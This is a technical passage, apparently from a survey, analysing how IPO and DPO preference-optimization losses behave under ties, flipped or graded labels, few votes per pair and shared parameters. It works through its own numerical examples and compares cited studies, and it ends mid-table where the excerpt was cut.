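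The flattening is defensible for two reasons. First, a Bradley-Terry reward measures how reliably raters choose a response and doesn't directly measure how much is at stake. About 3 raters in 10,000 would pick an answer with a reward of −8 over a typical answer from the pool, whether that answer is dangerous or merely garbled. Second, data rarely contain enough comparisons to tell extreme rewards apart. Such an answer wins about once in 3,000 comparisons on average, so a large gap between two extreme rewards mostly reflects the assumed shape of the link function.

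A more serious objection is that the ideal policy depends on the comparison set. This will seem odd to someone who believes that responses have a fixed quality, and no choice of β corrects it. The dependence is acceptable if the comparison set is itself meaningful, for example if μ is a competing model that one wants to beat.

### Raters with different rewards

So far all raters have shared one reward function. If each rater instead follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own reward function, the average preferences may not fit any single one. Suppose there are three equal groups of raters, each assigning rewards of 4, 2 and 0 to its first, second and third choices. One group ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Averaged over all raters, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.593. No single reward function can produce this cycle, even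 though each rater's own preferences are consistent.

The match with the win-rate tilt still holds, because its conditions don't involve rewards. A natural replacement for the reward tilt uses the average reward across raters, and IPO can differ from it even in which of two responses is more probable. For example, if 60% of raters give the first response a reward 2 higher than the second, and the other 40% give the second a reward 5 higher, the second response's average reward is 0.8 higher, but the first wins 53.1% of comparisons. With a uniform reference policy, IPO at β = 0.25 gives the first response a probability of 53%, while the average-reward tilt at coefficient 1 gives it 31%.

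Siththaranjan and colleagues study raters who always pick the response they value more, and prove that even unlimited comparisons don't always determine the order of the average utilities, so no other method can recover that order in general from comparisons alone. They also find that the order of the win rates matches the order of the averages if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on that distribution.

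Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, for such raters and a uniform μ, the win rate is the response's percentile in each rater's own ranking, averaged over raters. Each rater contributes between 0 and 1, however strongly they feel. This gives too little weight to a minority with much at stake, but it also prevents a few people with extreme preferences from dominating the result. They think either could be desirable, depending on the setting.

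### What happens at the extremes of β

The coefficient β is meant to move the policy between the reference and the raters' preferences. In 2024, Hu and colleagues proposed two criteria for how the policy should behave at the extremes of β. Both require the policy to approach π_ref as β grows without limit, but they have different requirements as β goes to zero.

The strong criterion requires the policy to approach an ideal distribution in which

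π(y) / (π(y) + π(y')) = P(y≻y') for every pair.

For example, if 75% of raters prefer y to y', the ideal distribution makes y three times as likely as y'. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this distribution is proportional to exp(r(y)) and does not depend on the reference policy. The weak criterion requires only that all probability go to the ideal distribution's most likely response.

IPO satisfies the weak criterion and fails the strong one. Its log-ratio differences are win-rate differences divided by β. As β grows, they shrink to zero and the policy approaches π_ref, while as β goes to zero, they grow without bound and the policy concentrates on the response with the highest win rate. If several responses tie for the highest, they share the probability in their reference proportions. DPO gives the same result provided that no preference is unanimous. IPO doesn't need this condition because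 its scores are bounded.

Hu and colleagues (2025) prove that no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can satisfy the strong criterion. For these two methods, this follows because training multiplies the reference odds between two responses by a factor that depends on the preferences and β. The final odds could be independent of π_ref only if that factor were zero or infinite, which would give one of the two responses zero probability.

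In a test with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, both DPO and IPO put essentially all probability on the first at a coefficient of 0.00001. This is unsurprising, because with a uniform μ the exact solution separates the first two responses by about 14,700 nats.

However, the limit isn't very informative about ordinary values of β. With a uniform reference, IPO's optimum for these preferences at β = 0.25 is 56%, 31% and 12%, which is near the ideal, and DPO's optimum at β = 1 matches the ideal exactly. The criticism matters more when the reference isn't uniform, because no value of β then removes the reference's influence without collapsing the policy.

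Suppose the reference policy is ideal on one prompt and poor on another, and raters have the same preferences on both. Hu and colleagues prove that these losses can't improve the policy on the second prompt without moving it away from the ideal on the first, because they change the odds by the same factor on both. For example, if the reference already gives the ideal 60%, 30% and 10%, IPO at β = 0.25 with a uniform μ changes this to 76%, 21% and 3%.

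Whether this is damage again depends on the intended distribution. A policy that matches the spread of human preferences loses diversity in this example. But IPO's objective rewards winning, and a model that already gives the favourite 60% of the time can win more often by giving it 76%. Someone who wants the proportional distribution should use a different loss. Hu and colleagues propose one that regresses π(y)/(π(y) + π(y')) on a weighted average of the same ratio under the reference policy and the binary label. Their loss satisfies the strong criterion when an ideal distribution exists.

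### Leaving the link unknown

IPO and DPO recover the reward tilt only under a specific link function, which is a straight line for IPO and the logistic function for DPO. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) drops this requirement and assumes that preferences depend on the difference in a shared reward through an unknown increasing function.

With three or more responses, the data can determine the relative sizes of reward differences, even though an unknown increasing function may have stretched them. Suppose that two sets of rewards explain the same preferences through different links, and let m be the function that converts differences in one set into differences in the other. Differences add up along a chain of responses, so m(a + b) = m(a) + m(b). If the data contain a rich enough range of differences, the only increasing functions with this property are straight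 lines through zero. The data therefore determine the rewards up to an additive constant and an overall scale. The constant has no effect on the policy, and a fixed budget for the KL divergence sets the scale.

Kallus develops three ways to train such a policy:

- alternate between updating the policy and refitting the link as an arbitrary increasing curve;
- estimate the average label at each value of the log-ratio difference, and use that estimate as the link;
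- apply DPO's logistic loss to the sum of the log-ratio differences from two comparisons, instead of to each comparison separately.

A simulation with ten responses per prompt and 1,000 comparisons generated preferences from a mixture of two logistic curves and moved the curves apart. All methods did well when the link was logistic. DPO got worse as the link departed from that shape, while the second method did best throughout. A test with a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model gave similar results, but with only four runs and more noise. These tests use DPO as the baseline, so they don't show how IPO would perform. The theory also still requires everyone to share one reward and one link, which the three groups of raters above don't.

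Setting the scale after training is useful for IPO too, because changing β multiplies all the log-ratio differences at IPO's optimum by the same factor. A model trained at one β can therefore stand in for models trained at others. Multiplying each log-ratio by a factor a gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y)^(1−a)·π(y)^a. Kallus samples from such mixtures by combining the two models' logits at each token. This is convenient but only approximates the formula, because it normalises at every token instead of once over the whole response.

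### Regression on rewards

If a reward function is already available, the simplest way to reach the reward tilt is to replace IPO's binary target with the reward difference and minimise the average of

( h(y,y') − [r(y) − r(y')]/β )².

The targets are differences of scores, so a policy can fit them all exactly, and the exact fit is the reward tilt. Neither μ nor the link affects this result as long as comparisons connect all the responses, and there is no ceiling at 1/β. *REBEL* (2024) repeats this regression, using the current policy as the reference for the next round, so t exact rounds are equivalent to one round at β/t. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) uses a similar loss to transfer a reward model's scores to a policy, and can train on unlimited unlabelled pairs. Matching the intended distribution then depends on having the right reward, which,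 as that paper acknowledges, is usually unknown. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) also treats the available reward as a noisy stand-in for the one behind the raters' choices. Random errors with mean zero average out under the squared loss, but the policy inherits systematic errors. If the reward model was fitted to binary picks with a logistic loss, the policy again depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption that IPO avoids.

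## How are ties, near-even pairs and wrong labels treated?

When raters split evenly between two responses, the expected-label target is zero, so the trained model keeps the reference policy's odds between them. If the reference policy produces one response ten times as often as the other, so does the trained model.

With only two responses and an even split, both have the same win rate. Moving probability from one to the other adds divergence from π_ref without raising the expected win rate, so IPO's optimum is π_ref. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result for DPO and points out that tied pairs therefore act as regularisation. For an evenly matched pair, conservative DPO's gradient is zero at h = 0, where the likelihoods are balanced only if they were balanced in the reference policy. *Geometric-Averaged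 Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* incorrectly claims that conservative DPO forces them to be balanced.

At β = 0.1, each percentage point of agreement above 50% adds 0.1 nats to the log-odds of the favourite. A 51–49 preference therefore raises its odds by about 11%, and a 55–45 preference by 65%. IPO responds to any majority, however small, but at 51–49 the noise in one label is about fifty times the signal.

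With more than two responses, IPO can still change the relative probability of two responses that raters split evenly on. Suppose raters split evenly between the first and second of three responses, but 90% prefer the first to the third and only 60% prefer the second to the third. Under uniform μ, the win rates of the first two responses differ by 0.1, so at β = 0.1 the log-odds of the first response against the second rise by one nat relative to the reference policy.

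### Three ways to record a tie

Azar and colleagues define the label as 1 or 0, so a rater who declares a tie has no label to give. Ties are common. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports their frequency on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median share of ties is 11.4%, and among closely matched pairs it is 21.1%.

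Someone preparing a dataset can handle each tie by picking a winner at random, labeling it ½, or discarding it. Let w, l and t be the shares of comparisons that y wins, loses and ties.

- With random winners, a share w + t/2 of the labels favours y, so the target is (w − l)/(2β).
- With half labels, a tie adds h² to the loss, since it pulls h towards zero. The mean of the three possible targets is again (w − l)/(2β).
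- Without the ties, the share of labels that favour y is w/(1 − t), and the target becomes (w − l)/(2β(1 − t)).

The table shows the results for 30% wins, 10% losses and 60% ties.

| Treatment of ties | Target | Target at β = 0.1 | Variance of the noisy target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random winner | 0.10/β | 1 nat | 24 |
| Half label | 0.10/β | 1 nat | 9 |
| Discard | 0.25/β | 2.5 nats | 18.75 |

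Labeling each tie with a random winner leads to the same population optimum as labeling it ½, because a coin toss between 0 and 1 has mean ½. The coin toss adds variance of 1/(4β²) on each tied comparison, which is 25 at β = 0.1. Ties make up 60% of the comparisons here, so using the half label reduces the variance by 15 on average across all comparisons.

The standard IPO loss can handle a half label if the tied pair is entered twice, once with each response as the winner, and each copy gets half the usual weight. The losses on the two copies then add up to h² plus a constant.

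Discarding ties multiplies the target by 1/(1 − t), which is 2.5 in this example. At Chatbot Arena's median tie rates, the factor would be 1.13 overall and 1.27 for closely matched pairs, though these rates describe pairs of models, and individual pairs of responses may vary more. If every pair had the same tie rate, discarding ties would have the same effect as lowering β to β(1 − t). Because ties are more common in close comparisons, discarding them exaggerates small preferences the most. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* finds a similar effect in model evaluation. Counting ties as half votes shrinks the smaller estimated margins, so leaving ties out makes two models seem easier to tell apart than they are.

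The right way to treat a tie depends on why raters called it. If they judged the two responses equally good, a label of 1/2 records their opinion. If they ran out of time, the tie is closer to a missing answer, and discarding it gives a better estimate of what they would have picked.

### Discarding ties changes the weights too

With many responses, discarding ties also changes how much each pair counts. Under independent sampling, the weight of a pair falls from μ(y)·μ(y') to μ(y)·μ(y')·(1 − t), where t is the probability of a tie and varies by pair. The two responses in the remaining pairs are no longer independent draws, so the win-rate tilt is no longer the optimum in general.

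The right-hand side of the normal equations adds up each response's wins minus its losses, so ties affect only the left-hand side. A tie with a half label pulls the odds between the two responses toward their reference odds, and discarding the tie removes that pull.

This can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B and prefer B to C in 75% of comparisons, with no ties in either pair. They prefer A to C in 40% of comparisons and call the other 60% ties. With half labels for ties and uniform μ, A scores 0.70 against C and B scores 0.75, so B ends up 0.17 nats ahead of A at β = 0.1. If the ties are dropped, A wins every remaining comparison with C and ends up 0.56 nats ahead of B.

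Developers still often discard ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues quote the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who trained DPO only on pairs with a clear winner and dropped pairs of similar responses. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) extends DPO to ranked groups of responses and does not compare tied ones, so ties contribute no gradient. Without a gradient, a tied pair can drift with the rest of training, whereas a half label pulls it back toward a target of zero.

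### Giving ties their own probability

Chen, Yang and colleagues let DPO predict ties by replacing the Bradley-Terry model with one of two older models that have three outcomes. Both models depend on the reward difference d = β·h.

The Rao-Kupper model assumes that a judge can't perceive small differences and declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α. The probability of a win falls to σ(d − α), and the probability not assigned to either response winning goes to a tie. The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, with a constant ν that sets how common ties are. Both models use the negative log probability of the recorded outcome as the loss, so a recorded win raises d and a recorded tie pulls it towards zero. The experiments used constants that make two equally good responses tie half the time.

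For the Davidson model this setting is ν = 1, and the formulas then simplify to

P(win) = σ(d/2)², P(tie) = 2·σ(d/2)·σ(−d/2), P(loss) = σ(−d/2)².

Taking logarithms shows that the loss of the Davidson variant, as Chen, Yang and colleagues ran it, is twice the DPO loss with coefficient β/2 and ties labeled 1/2, plus a constant. Minimizing it is therefore equivalent to running DPO with those settings.

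The Davidson model also gives a reason for discarding ties. Under this model, wins and losses occur in the ratio exp(d) to 1 whatever ν is. If the model is true, the decisive votes alone are enough to estimate the reward difference d, and DPO without the ties has the right target for each pair. This reason doesn't apply to IPO, because its target doesn't estimate a reward difference.

The experiments covered translation and summarisation. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic quality measure, scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Ordinary DPO needs a winner even in a tied pair, so the higher-scoring translation counted as the winner. For summarisation, the tied pair for each prompt was the pair that an earlier DPO run separated least.

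Adding tied pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO perform worse at nearly every distance from the reference policy. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson variants, trained on the same tied pairs, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained without ties and stayed closer to the reference policy.

If the winner of a tied pair is close to random, comparing ordinary DPO with the Davidson variant is roughly the same as comparing random winners with half labels. The two have the same population optimum apart from the factor of two in β, and the comparison covered a range of β. The gain therefore probably comes from removing label noise in a finite dataset, as the variances above suggest.

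At β = 0.1, the translation model trained with DPO on clear pairs alone gave new tied pairs reward differences with a mean of 0.7 but a standard deviation of 13.2, so it strongly favoured one response or the other in most of these pairs. The Davidson variant reduced the standard deviation to 2.0 and the Rao-Kupper variant to 1.3.

These results concern DPO, and the ties came from the researchers' selection rules, whereas raters may declare ties for other reasons. A tie model is less necessary for IPO, because the regression uses only the mean of the label, and labeling a tie as 1/2 already gives that mean.

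### Labels flipped at a constant rate

Now suppose that each label has the same chance ε of being the wrong way round, whichever responses the rater sees. A true share p then becomes

(1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)·(p − ½),

and the expected-label target becomes (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)/β. Every target shrinks by the same factor, and so does every difference in win rate. The optimum is therefore exactly the one that clean labels would give at the larger coefficient β/(1 − 2ε).

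| Flip rate ε | Target for a unanimous pair at β = 0.1 | Equivalent β with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 nats | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 4 nats | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 3 nats | 0.167 |
| 0.4 | 1 nat | 0.5 |

Flips of this kind never change the order of the log-ratios when ε is below one half. When ε is one half, the labels are pure noise and the optimum is π_ref.

DPO behaves differently because the logit is nonlinear. When 10% of labels are flipped, its target falls by 20% for a 60–40 pair and by 54% for a 99–1 pair, so changing β can't restore the optimum for clean labels.

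Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for flipped labels by changing the loss. They weight the loss for the recorded label by 1 − ε, subtract ε times the loss for the opposite label, and divide by 1 − 2ε. On average over the flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. They note that the method also works for IPO. Expanding the squares shows that the corrected loss is ordinary IPO with margin 1/(2β(1 − 2ε)), plus a constant. The correction amounts to lowering β by the same factor by which the noise had effectively raised it, so anyone who tunes β on clean validation data may already be making this correction.

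Label smoothing adds the loss for the opposite label with weight ε instead of subtracting it, so the IPO margin becomes (1 − 2ε)/(2β). If a fraction ε of the labels are also wrong, the margin shrinks again, for a total factor of (1 − 2ε)².

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for their corrected DPO implies that it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean data, where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 40%, that is 25 times as many.

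### Is IPO more robust to wrong labels?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the common view that IPO is more robust than DPO because a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. This holds at the optimum for a pair with many labels. Changing a share δ of the labels moves IPO's target by at most δ/β, so at β = 0.1, one wrong label in a hundred lowers the target for an otherwise unanimous pair from 5 nats to 4.9.

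Under IPO, the gradient from a wrong label has no upper bound, because the slope of a squared loss grows with the distance from the target. If the wrong label sets a target of −5, its gradient is twice as large for a pair that has correctly reached +5 as for one still at zero. It is larger still if other training has pushed h beyond the margin. The slope of DPO's loss in h never exceeds β in magnitude, so DPO, unlike IPO, has bounded influence in the usual statistical sense.

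The experiment by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues doesn't support the common view either. They trained a GPT-2 model on 10,000 preference pairs to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward and 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.82 for IPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.99 for their corrected DPO. At 400 steps, however, IPO was ahead of DPO, with 0.83 against 0.72.

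At this flip rate, IPO's effective coefficient is five times the nominal one, so the theory suggests a weak result. The results include only one configuration per method, so they can't show whether IPO with a fifth of its β would have matched the other methods.

### When the flip rate varies

If the flip rate ε(y,y') differs between pairs, each target shrinks by its own factor, 1 − 2ε(y,y'), and no single β can correct for this. With several responses, this can change their order. Suppose raters split evenly between the first and second of three responses, while 90% truly prefer the first to the third and 80% truly prefer the second to the third. With uniform μ and β = 0.1, the first leads the second by 0.33 nats. But if 40% of the labels comparing the first with the third are wrong, because checking the first takes expertise, only 58% of the recorded labels favor the first over the third,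 and the first ends up 0.73 nats behind the second.

Label flips in one direction can reverse the sign of the target even for an isolated pair. Suppose 60% of raters really prefer the shorter response, but 30% of them mistakenly pick the longer one because it looks more thorough, and no one makes the opposite mistake. The shorter response then wins only 42% of the recorded comparisons, so the target favors the longer one.

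Differences in reliability between raters are less of a problem. Cao, Xu and colleagues (*RE-PO*, 2025) estimate a separate reliability for each rater, but they note that a pool of raters is equivalent to one rater with the average reliability. The flip rate for IPO is then constant again, as long as every pair is equally likely to go to an unreliable rater.

A model that supplies the labels may make the same mistake every time. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) train a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, using 500 human-labelled pairs, then use it to label up to 50,000 more for DPO, IPO and other methods. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the classifier agrees with the human labels 57% to 62% of the time. If its errors were random flips, they would multiply IPO's effective β by between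 four and seven, but the classifier always gives the same answer for the same pair, so each pair enters the regression as unanimous. It also scores each response separately, so its labels can't form a cycle. IPO therefore converges to a policy based on the classifier's own ranking, and more labels from the same classifier wouldn't correct its errors.

Binary labels alone can't separate mistakes from disagreement. A pair with 60% of the labels on one side may reflect a real 60–40 split, or unanimous raters whose labels are wrong 40% of the time. Galatolo and Beloucif put agreement between raters on HH-RLHF at about 63%. If every pair had the same split, this would correspond to roughly 75–25, or to unanimous raters whose labels are wrong about 25% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO's target is 2.5 nats in both cases. This is correct if the disagreement is real, but if the raters are unanimous, the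 target should be 5 nats.

Some methods try to identify wrong labels during training. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) assigns weights to three possibilities for each pair: the label is right, it is reversed, or the two responses are too close for a clear preference. The weights depend on how strongly the current model favours the recorded winner compared with other recent pairs. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next best method.

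They applied this method only to DPO. In IPO, the same weights, q_right and q_reversed, would give a target of (q_right − q_reversed)/(2β). The method could mistake a minority opinion for an error. If it reversed every minority label on a pair where opinion really splits 60–40, the target at β = 0.1 would rise from 1 nat to 5 nats.

RE-PO estimates the probability that each label is correct. Cao and colleagues report that a version based on IPO raised Llama 3 8B's win rate from 41.6% to 48.6% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. But this version turns the IPO loss into a probability before training, which gives a logistic loss with coefficient 2/β. For a label known to be correct, this loss has an infinite target, as in DPO. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective can differ from the original for losses like IPO's, so the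 gain doesn't show how IPO itself responds to cleaner labels.

### Graded labels, and a formula that doesn't follow

Conservative IPO, which regresses h on (2p̂ − 1)/(2β), keeps IPO's optimum if the estimated share p̂ is right. Its target is linear in p̂, so estimation errors with mean zero average out, but systematic errors remain. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* took p̂ from PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, and most values were above 0.95 on the original pairs of popular datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Agreement between human raters on HH-RLHF is much lower, so the model's confidence is a poor estimate of the share of humans who would agree.

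The paper's own proposal, geometric IPO, starts from a substitution. It replaces the winner's probability with π(y)^p̂·π(y')^(1−p̂) and the loser's with the same expression with the exponents exchanged, in both the policy and the reference. The log-ratio difference then becomes (2p̂ − 1)·h, and the IPO loss becomes

( (2p̂ − 1)·h − 1/(2β) )² = (2p̂ − 1)²·( h − 1/(2β(2p̂ − 1)) )².

The paper instead prints (2p̂ − 1)²·( h − 1/(2β) )². This loss has the same weight but a different target, so it doesn't follow from the substitution. The gradient the paper lists for geometric IPO is zero at the substitution's target and not at the printed one, so it is unclear which version the experiments used. The table gives the targets, in nats, for an isolated pair at β = 0.1.

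| p̂ | Conservative IPO | Geometric IPO as printed | Geometric IPO by substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | none | none |

Under the substitution, the optimum places the two responses further apart when raters agree less. Under the printed loss, disagreement lowers only the pair's weight, which is 0.04 for a 60–40 pair and 0.81 for a 95–5 pair. Both versions have zero gradient at an exact tie, so the pair has no effect on training.

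The weights matter more when there are several responses, because the regression then has to compromise between pairs. For example, suppose three responses have preference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 between neighbours and 0.778 between the first and last, and all three pairs are compared equally often at β = 0.1. The printed loss puts the responses in the 60–40 pair only 1.4 nats apart, because the other two pairs outweigh it, while conservative IPO puts them 0.9 nats apart.

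The optimum of the printed loss also depends on how many votes go into p̂. With one vote per comparison, p̂ is always 1 for the recorded winner, and the loss is ordinary IPO, with a target of 1 nat for an isolated 60–40 pair. The target rises to 2.3 nats with three votes and 5 nats with unlimited votes. Collecting more votes therefore moves the policy further from the raters' split, even though it measures that split more accurately.

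### What the experiments compared

The 2024 experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. To estimate p̂, PaLM 2-L was asked which of two responses was better, and the probabilities it gave to "(1)" and "(2)" were averaged over both orders of the responses. The original pairs were very one-sided, so new pairs matched winning responses against PaLM 2-L's own, which gave more p̂ values between 0.7 and 0.9. Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday planning tasks, also had two variants with fewer confident labels, Skewed and Stairs. The table shows how often each trained model's response beat one from PaLM 2-L, as judged by PaLM 2-L.

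| Dataset | Before preference training | IPO | Conservative IPO | Geometric IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 62.8% | 80.4% | 81.9% | 87.2% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 62.6% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 16.2% | 20.4% | 19.7% | 21.9% |
| Plasma Plan | 47.7% | 56.2% | 55.2% | 58.7% |
| Plasma Plan Skewed | 47.7% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 54.1% |
| Plasma Plan Stairs | 47.7% | 58.4% | 56.1% | 61.0% |

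Geometric IPO came first on all six datasets, but it ran at half the β of the other two, which doubles the full margin. Its lead could come from the larger margin, the weights, or both. The paper reports statistically significant gains, but each setting had only one training run, and a test across prompts doesn't account for variation between runs. PaLM 2-L also supplied the labels, helped choose the final checkpoint and judged the results.

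The comparison between ordinary and conservative IPO is better controlled, since both used the same β. However, it doesn't test sampled binary labels against graded ones, because the binary labels were made from the same p̂ by always choosing the response it favoured. For a pair with p̂ = 0.7, ordinary IPO's target was therefore the full margin, while conservative IPO's was 40% of that. Conservative IPO did better on two datasets and worse on four, and most of the differences were a percentage point or two. The exception was Skewed, which has no p̂ of 0.8 or above. On that dataset, conservative IPO led by almost five points, and ordinary IPO didn't improve on the starting model.

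Win rates are also an indirect measure of the target. The models generated text by always taking the most likely next token, so the judge saw one response per prompt and the odds between responses barely affected the result. In the same paper, conservative DPO predicted preferences best on average but often produced worse responses than ordinary DPO, so a policy can reproduce the raters' split well and still have a lower win rate.

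None of three later studies trained IPO on labels that recorded how divided the raters were about each pair. *ADPO* (2025) compared hard and graded labels for DPO-type losses in 12 synthetic settings. Hard labels did better in seven, including most of those with heavy noise, and graded labels did better in five. In Cho and colleagues' main experiments, label-smoothed DPO did worse than plain DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons. Cao and colleagues tested label smoothing with IPO, and on AlpacaEval 2 it lowered Llama 3 8B's win rate from 41.6% to 38.2% and raised Mistral 7B's from 28.0% to 28.7%. But smoothing uses the same p̂ for every pair, which for IPO has the same effect as a larger β.

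## What do finite datasets and real training runs reach instead?

The fixed points derived so far assume unlimited labels for every prompt. Most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, and a large language model has enough parameters to fit every comparison separately. If it fits them all, h(winner, loser) reaches 1/(2β) on every recorded pair and the training loss falls to zero. A pair on which raters are evenly split ends at +1/(2β) or −1/(2β), depending on which rater labeled it.

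### How many votes a pair needs

Suppose n raters label a pair and k of them pick y. The average loss on that pair is smallest at

h(y,y') = (k/n − ½)/β,

which is the expected-label target with the observed share in place of the true one. The fitted value is right on average, but it varies from sample to sample with standard error

√(p(1 − p)/n) / β.

The table gives targets and standard errors in nats at β = 0.1.

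| Split among raters | Target | Standard error, 1 vote | 4 votes | 100 votes | Votes needed for a target of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | – |
| 60–40 | 1 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.49 | 96 |
| 75–25 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 0.43 | 12 |
| 90–10 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3 |

When annotators prefer one response 60% of the time and the pair has only one label, the standard deviation of the label noise is almost five times the target. Tuning β doesn't reduce this ratio, because it scales the target and the noise by the same factor.

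A few datasets have several votes per pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* uses the AlpacaFarm validation data, where four raters judged each pair. If raters in general are evenly split on a pair, four votes still have a one-in-eight chance of being unanimous, and IPO would then fit the full margin. DPO's target for a unanimous pair would be infinite, so the paper replaces a zero share of dissenting votes with 0.001. At β = 0.1, DPO's target is then 69 nats, which mostly reflects the choice of 0.001.

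A larger dataset doesn't necessarily reduce the noise. If every new comparison comes with a new prompt and the model fits each comparison separately, the error on each even pair is 5 nats whether there are a thousand comparisons or a million.

Fitting single labels can score worse on IPO's own objective than not training at all. For example, if the only two responses are a 60–40 pair, μ and π_ref are uniform, and β = 0.1, the population optimum gives the favourite 73% probability and scores 0.512, against 0.500 for the reference policy. A policy fitted to one label gives the recorded winner 99.3% probability. Its expected win rate is 0.510, because the favourite is the recorded winner six times in ten, but its KL penalty is 0.065, so it scores 0.445.

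At this β, fitting one label is better than keeping the reference policy only if at least 76% of raters agree. At 76%, two randomly chosen raters would give the same answer about 63% of the time, which is also the agreement rate that Galatolo and Beloucif give for HH-RLHF.

### Is the margin the same for every pair?

Rho's uniform margin therefore describes the fit to single labels, not the population optimum. He contrasts it with DPO, which he says aims to match the true reward difference, but this compares IPO on one label per pair with DPO on unlimited labels. With one label per pair, DPO's target is also uniform, since it is infinite for every recorded winner. With unlimited labels, both methods have targets that vary with how strongly one response is preferred.

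Rho's own method first trains a reward model on the comparisons, then uses its estimated reward differences to weight each pair in the DPO loss. Those estimates vary in size only because the reward model learns patterns that many comparisons share. A reward model that fitted every label separately would estimate a huge reward difference in favor of every recorded winner. A policy trained with IPO can also learn shared patterns, so the question is how much it averages across comparisons in this way during training.

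### Averaging over pairs that never repeat

The effect of shared parameters is easiest to see in a log-linear policy, which scores each response by θ·φ(y). Here φ(y) is a fixed list of features of the response, and training adjusts only their weights θ. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, compare this to fine-tuning only the last layer of a language model. With a uniform reference policy,

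h(y,y') = θ·(φ(y) − φ(y')),

and IPO becomes ordinary least squares, with the closed-form solution

θ̂ = (1/(2β))·(XᵀX)⁻¹·Xᵀ1.

Each row of X holds the winner's features minus the loser's, and 1 is a column of ones. (The reference policy doesn't have to be uniform if the linear score is added to log π_ref instead.)

Every comparison in this formula has the same target, 1/(2β), but the solution is graded. Suppose the only feature is whether a response cites a source, and each of N prompts has one response that does and one that doesn't. The row is +1 if the response with the citation won and −1 if it lost. If it won k times, XᵀX is N and Xᵀ1 is 2k − N, so

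θ̂ = (k/N − ½)/β.

This is the value that N votes on a single pair would give, although no pair was labelled twice.

The drawback is that the policy can't distinguish prompts that share the same features. If 90% of raters want a citation on half of these prompts and 40% want one on the other half, the targets at β = 0.1 are 4 nats and −1 nat. The policy settles at their average, 1.5 nats, on all the prompts, and more labels won't change this.

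With more features, the policy can distinguish more prompts but also fits more of the noise. If raters split evenly on all N comparisons and X has d independent columns, the least-squares fit retains a fraction d/N of the noise variance. At β = 0.1, the typical error is then 5·√(d/N) nats, or 1.4 nats with 50,000 comparisons and 4,000 features. If there are as many independent features as comparisons, the policy fits every label exactly and the error is the full 5 nats.

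Ramesh and colleagues point out that the stability of the solution depends on the rank of X. When features outnumber comparisons, XᵀX has no inverse and the loss has many minimisers. If the rows are also linearly independent, they all fit every training margin exactly. The minimisers agree on the training pairs but can produce different margins on new ones.

Their experiments also show how information about the strength of a preference can be lost before training starts. They used survey data that give, for each country, the share of people who chose each answer. For IPO, they labeled the most popular answer the winner and a randomly chosen other answer the loser, so a narrow lead and a wide one produced the same label. The policy could still learn how often a kind of answer comes first, but not by how much it leads.

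Comparing each response with several others also reduces the noise. Suppose a prompt has m responses, raters split evenly on every pair, and each pair gets one independent label. Solving the normal equations then gives a standard error of √(2/m)/(2β) for every log-ratio difference. At β = 0.1 this is 5 nats for two responses, 3.5 for four, 2.2 for ten and 1 for fifty. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, has four responses per prompt, but GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so their errors may be correlated and average out less.

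### What early stopping does

Stopping early doesn't average labels by itself. If each comparison had its own parameter, gradient descent would move every parameter towards its target margin at the same rate. Stopping halfway would leave a pair with evenly split preferences at ±2.5 nats instead of ±5, the same result as doubling β.

It helps when comparisons share some parameters and not others. Take 100 prompts from the citation example and let

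h = a + b_i on prompt i,

where a is common to all prompts and b_i belongs to one prompt. Raters preferred the response with the citation on 60 of them, so the average target at β = 0.1 is 1 nat. Every comparison pulls on a, but only one pulls on each b_i. As a result, gradient descent fits the average of the 100 targets 101 times as fast as it fits the deviations from that average.

| | h where the citation won | h where it lost | h on a new prompt |
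|---|---|---|---|
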